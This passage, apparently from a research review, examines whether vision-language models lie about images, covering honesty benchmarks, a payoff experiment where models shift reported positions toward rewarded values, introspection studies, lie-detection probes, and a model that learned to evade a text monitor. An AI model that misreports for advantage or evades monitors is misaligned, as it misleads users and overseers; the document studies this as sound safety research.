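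*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. Qwen's probe for a worker's distance from an excavator does not meet this requirement, because it failed on unedited photographs. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs.

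*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as people rely on beliefs. A belief that the banana is blue should affect more than one answer. For example, the model should also pick out that banana when asked for the odd one in a bowl of yellow ones. The patching experiments mostly tested a single answer, and their results differ on how much the evidence affects even that.

The last criterion makes it hard to show that a misreport is a lie. If the evidence for blue affects nothing the model does, it isn't a belief, so "yellow" doesn't contradict one, and if it fully controls the answer, the model says "blue" and there is no misreport. A liar's belief affects other behaviour but not the statement, as when a driver brakes for a red light and later tells the police it was green. A VLM would do the same if it said "yellow" while steering a robot arm to put the banana in the bin for blue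 objects. The misreport studies described earlier didn't look for this kind of behaviour.

Another problem with treating colour information at the image positions as a belief is that, in the usual prompt order, it is there before the model processes the question. This makes it more like a person's visual impression, which can conflict with what the person believes. Someone looking at an illusion, for example, can see two lines as unequal while believing they are equal. We therefore think most of the evidence for misreports concerns something closer to an impression than a belief.

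### Judging answers without beliefs

Some researchers define deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines it as misrepresenting the truth in a way that can influence the recipient's behaviour, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This definition follows research on animals in leaving out intent, because researchers haven't settled whether intent is a useful concept for language models.

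The main argument for such a definition is practical. If a VLM tells a doctor that a fractured bone is intact, the patient suffers the same harm whether or not the model believed otherwise. On this view, a system and its developers are accountable for a mismatch between what it registers and what it reports, even if it is unclear what, if anything, the system believes. The definition also works for closed models. By contrast, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" when researchers can't tell what a system takes to be true.

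In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) accepts that behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but argues they explain too little. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of its outputs describe a concealed crime, although nothing in the machine favours concealment.

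To find out whether a false answer comes from a deceptive mechanism, Shkolnikov suggests first ruling out random sampling by checking that the false answer had the highest score. Researchers should also check whether the model prefers falsehoods that bring some advantage over those that don't. A preference that changes with what the recipient already knows would be stronger evidence. Even then, the strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data.

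A researcher could easily apply the check on the recipient's knowledge to the banana by telling the model that the user can see the picture too. A language prior should still favour "yellow", but a model trying to mislead the user would have less reason to say it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar distinction. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the second kind of deception, because developers can find and correct reflexive deception with ordinary behavioural tests. A misreport caused by a language prior is closer to the opossum's reflexive deception.

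### Two honesty benchmarks

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by how often a VLM declines to answer questions that can't be answered from an image. The benchmark has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. Some questions, such as why elephants have gathered by the water, need context from outside the image. Others have a false premise, ask for an opinion or a philosophical judgement, or are too vague to interpret. Several VLMs wrote the questions, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that at least three of five strong models tried to answer.

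The 28 models tested declined 21.3% of the questions on average. Rates ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, a model of similar size. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, the average is a poor guide to how often models decline unanswerable questions in general.

MoHoBench's refusal rate also counts some answers as dishonest when they may not be. A model that suggests the elephants came to drink is making a sensible guess, and a model that mistakes white sand for snow and accepts a false premise about a blizzard has made a perception error. About a third of the questions ask for opinions or philosophical judgements, which needn't contradict anything the model believes. Unlike TRAPSBench, MoHoBench has no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The benchmark also can't detect a misreport about a blue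 banana's colour, because the image answers that question.

MASK comes closer to testing for lies. Each of its 1,500 text-only examples includes a *pressure prompt* that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie.

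The paper lists lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Some of the drop in honesty may come from the scoring. Larger models more often gave consistent answers when asked neutrally, so more of their contradictions could count as lies. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its statements afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

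Smith and colleagues doubt that all of these contradictions are lies. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding a facility that has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid obvious role-play, but they rely on the scenario to supply the intent to mislead and don't test for it separately.

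A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim. They suspect that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case the claim wasn't a lie.

MASK's method would miss many visual misreports because it infers beliefs from answers. Suppose a model calls a blue banana yellow every time someone asks neutrally. The method would record "yellow" as the model's belief and count the same answer under pressure as honest, even if a probe could read blue from the hidden states throughout. MASK compares two reports made under different conditions, while studies of misreports compare a report with internal evidence, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

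*Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 VLMs and compared their honesty scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game. It found no significant relationship, but 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models describe images honestly, since MASK contains no images.

### Paying a model to misreport

*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) tested whether a stated payoff changes what a vision-language model reports about an image. The image shows a red circle above a whole number on an axis from 0 to 20. The model advises a client who can't see the image and will move to whatever number the model reports. In some trials, the model earns the most if the client ends up at the circle's position, and in others if the client ends up three units to the left or right of it.

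Each scene also appears as text that gives the position, and as the image and text together. A neutral question in a separate conversation tests whether the model can read the position from the image. The table shows how many of 120 reports gave exactly the rewarded position, which is three units from the true position.

| | Text | Image | Image and text | Images read correctly when asked neutrally |
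|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 120 | 87 | 120 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 120 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 6 | 21 | 75 |

Both Qwen models reported the correct position for every image when that answer had the highest payoff, but when a wrong position had the highest payoff, they usually gave that one instead. The rewarded direction varied between scenes, so a general preference for higher or lower numbers can't explain this. The results therefore pass Shkolnikov's test of whether false answers follow the advantage.

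The smaller Qwen model shifted its reports less reliably with images than with text, but it doesn't seem to have been more honest with images. Of the 33 image reports that didn't give the rewarded position, only 20 gave the true one, and most of the rest overshot the rewarded position or went the wrong way. The model also told the truth more often when a shift to the left earned the most reward (18 of 60 scenes) than when a shift to the right did (2 of 60), a difference that a preference for honesty shouldn't produce.

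The prompt states that the payments are simulated, and a model trained to follow instructions may have read the description of the payoff as a request for the rewarded number. In a later study, Hasani Balyani told four models that the client wanted the true value, and three of them still shifted every report based on text. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show that the models were trying to mislead the client, and Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent. A model's answer to the neutral question also shows only that it can read the image, not what it read when it gave the shifted report.

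Even with these limits, the experiment is a better test of visual honesty than MoHoBench or MASK, because it checks what the model can see and gives the model a reason to report something else. Adding a probe for the circle's position would show whether the hidden states still contain the true position when the model reports a false one.

### The label "visual sycophancy"

Hong and Quan use the term "visual sycophancy" for cases where a model registers that an image is blank but invents an answer anyway. Sycophancy usually means giving up a correct answer for one that a user seems to prefer, which is how *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses the word. That paper compares a model's descriptions of an image with and without user pressure, so it can measure the user's influence. Hong and Quan acknowledge in a footnote that their test involved no such pressure, and they suggest "visual akrasia"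 (acting against one's own better evidence) as an equally good name.

We think both names go beyond the evidence. "Sycophancy" implies the model invents an answer to please someone, and "akrasia" implies it has reached a better judgement and then ignored it. Training that rewards the answers users like could cause the behaviour, but so could training data in which every question comes with a real picture. A researcher could separate these explanations by having some users say they expect a normal photograph and others say they suspect the upload failed. If the model invented answers more often for users who expected a photograph, "sycophancy" would be easier to defend. Until then, "fabrication" describes the behaviour without assuming a cause.

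### "I can see it clearly"

When a model outputs "I can see it clearly", the sentence describes the model as well as the image. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped cause it. Otherwise the model may have produced the sentence because people often write similar things.

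Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report internally, so a model doesn't qualify if it reads its own confident answer and infers that it saw the object clearly. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for this last condition.

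Lindsey tested Claude models by adding the pattern for a known concept to their hidden states and asking whether they noticed an injected "thought". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but accepted it as intentional if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. The model's report of whether it had intended the word therefore depended partly on its earlier hidden states.

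Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models in injection experiments only notice that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected injections with few false alarms, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When asked to choose between a changed prompt, a changed internal state and no change, neither model could reliably tell the three apart. Detecting injections is therefore weak evidence that these models can introspect, though the results don't prove that they can't.

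Other results are also mixed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where the model locates it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. But it also cites a study in which models' judgements about language tracked their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

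Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a similar experiment on six VLMs. The models had to say what they saw in an image, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. When shown a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B reported and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, in 35% of trials. It reported an injection in 3 of the 972 trials that had none. For five of the models, the researchers could also compare how often they named the concept when asked about injected thoughts and when asked for the first word that came to mind. Only Gemma-3-27B named it more often when asked about injected thoughts.

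Gemma-3-27B was much less reliable about where a concept came from. When the image showed an unrelated object, the success rate fell from 35% to 3%. When the researchers added the visual pattern for a concept at the image positions, the model reported seeing the object in 47% of trials and never reported an injection. After the same kind of change, it mentioned an object that wasn't there in 87% of its captions for real photographs.

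In these cases, the hidden states at the image positions caused the model to report seeing the object. The report reflected those states but was wrong about the photograph. A model's claim to see something can therefore depend on its visual state without guaranteeing that the object is there.

These experiments don't show what causes a model to say it sees something *clearly*. One way to test this would be to add noise to the hidden states at the image positions while leaving the photograph unchanged. If the model stopped saying it could see clearly, and similar noise elsewhere had less effect, this would show that the claim depends on its visual state. Blurring the photograph instead wouldn't settle the question, because anyone can tell that a photograph is blurred without examining their own mind. The noise test might work with Gemma-3-27B, which reported an injection in up to 46% of trials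 when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added strong random patterns at the image positions of a grey image.

### Investigating an error

Suppose a VLM that monitors a boiler reports normal pressure when the gauge reads dangerously high. Investigators should save the exact image, prompt and settings and, if they can, the scores of the alternative answers. If "high" had the highest score and the model sampled "normal" by chance, they should fix the sampling settings first.

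If "normal" scored highest, investigators can ask the same question without the operator's instructions. A correct answer would suggest that something in the instructions affected the report, such as a reward for raising fewer alarms. If the model is still wrong and investigators have access to its hidden states, probes can help show whether those states contain the reading.

Asking the model why it said "normal" is less useful. Shkolnikov warns against treating a later explanation as evidence of an earlier state, because the new question changes the hidden states. The model may also read the gauge again and present the new reading as what it saw the first time. An incident report should call the false report a lie only if there is evidence that the model used the true reading in some other way and that the false report served a purpose.

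### Training rewards

A reward for correct answers discourages both perception failures and misreports. A reward for declining unanswerable questions is meant to encourage honesty, but if the model isn't penalized for declining answerable ones, its best policy is to decline everything. If human raters prefer confident descriptions, training can teach the model to write "I can see it clearly" regardless of what its hidden states contain. Developers could instead reward calibrated confidence on sharp and degraded versions of the same images.

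Telling a model to be honest has a limited effect. When Ren and colleagues added this instruction to the system prompt, the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models rose by 12.2 and 8.8 points. The instruction is also unlikely to help if the relevant information never reaches the answer.

Developers could ask a model to write down what it sees before giving its report. In Hasani Balyani's experiment, this nearly removed the difference between images and text for the smaller Qwen model, apparently because the model then shifted its reports more reliably. Writing down the position left a record in which an overseer could see that the model had read 9 and reported 12, but it didn't make the model more honest.

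### Probes that detect lies

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. This definition does not require intent, but researchers still need examples in which they know what the model believes. One way to find them is to look for clear evidence in the conversation, such as software tool output that contradicts the model's statement.

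A model may fail to encode what a photograph clearly shows. If researchers labelled it a lie every time a model called a blue banana yellow, they would train a lie-detection probe partly on perception failures, and the probe might learn to detect visual errors in general. They would first need to separate perception failures from misreports. Even a misreport may not contradict what the model believes.

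False alarms are also a problem if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, and a probe detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of the other answers. The probe would flag 90 lies and 999 other answers, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. A flag would justify investigating an answer, but not accusing the model of lying.

Developers might also want to penalise a model in training whenever the probe flags an answer. The model could then learn to report what it registers, or its hidden states could change so that the probe no longer detects the conflict. Both changes would reduce the penalty equally, so training could produce either one.

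Smith and colleagues discuss a related example from research on loan applications. A language model summarised each application, and a second copy of it decided whether to approve the loan. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. Smith and colleagues point out that this could have been a learned habit, with no plan to deceive. The example shows that a model can learn in training to evade a monitor while continuing the behaviour. But this monitor read text, so the example doesn't show that a model would learn to evade a probe.

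If a VLM did learn to evade a probe, its misreports would look like perception failures. The model would still call the blue banana yellow, but the probe would no longer find blue in its hidden states, and the developers might waste time improving an encoder that already worked. To check for this, they could train a new probe on the finished model. If the new probe finds blue where the old one doesn't, training has hidden the evidence from the old probe without removing it.
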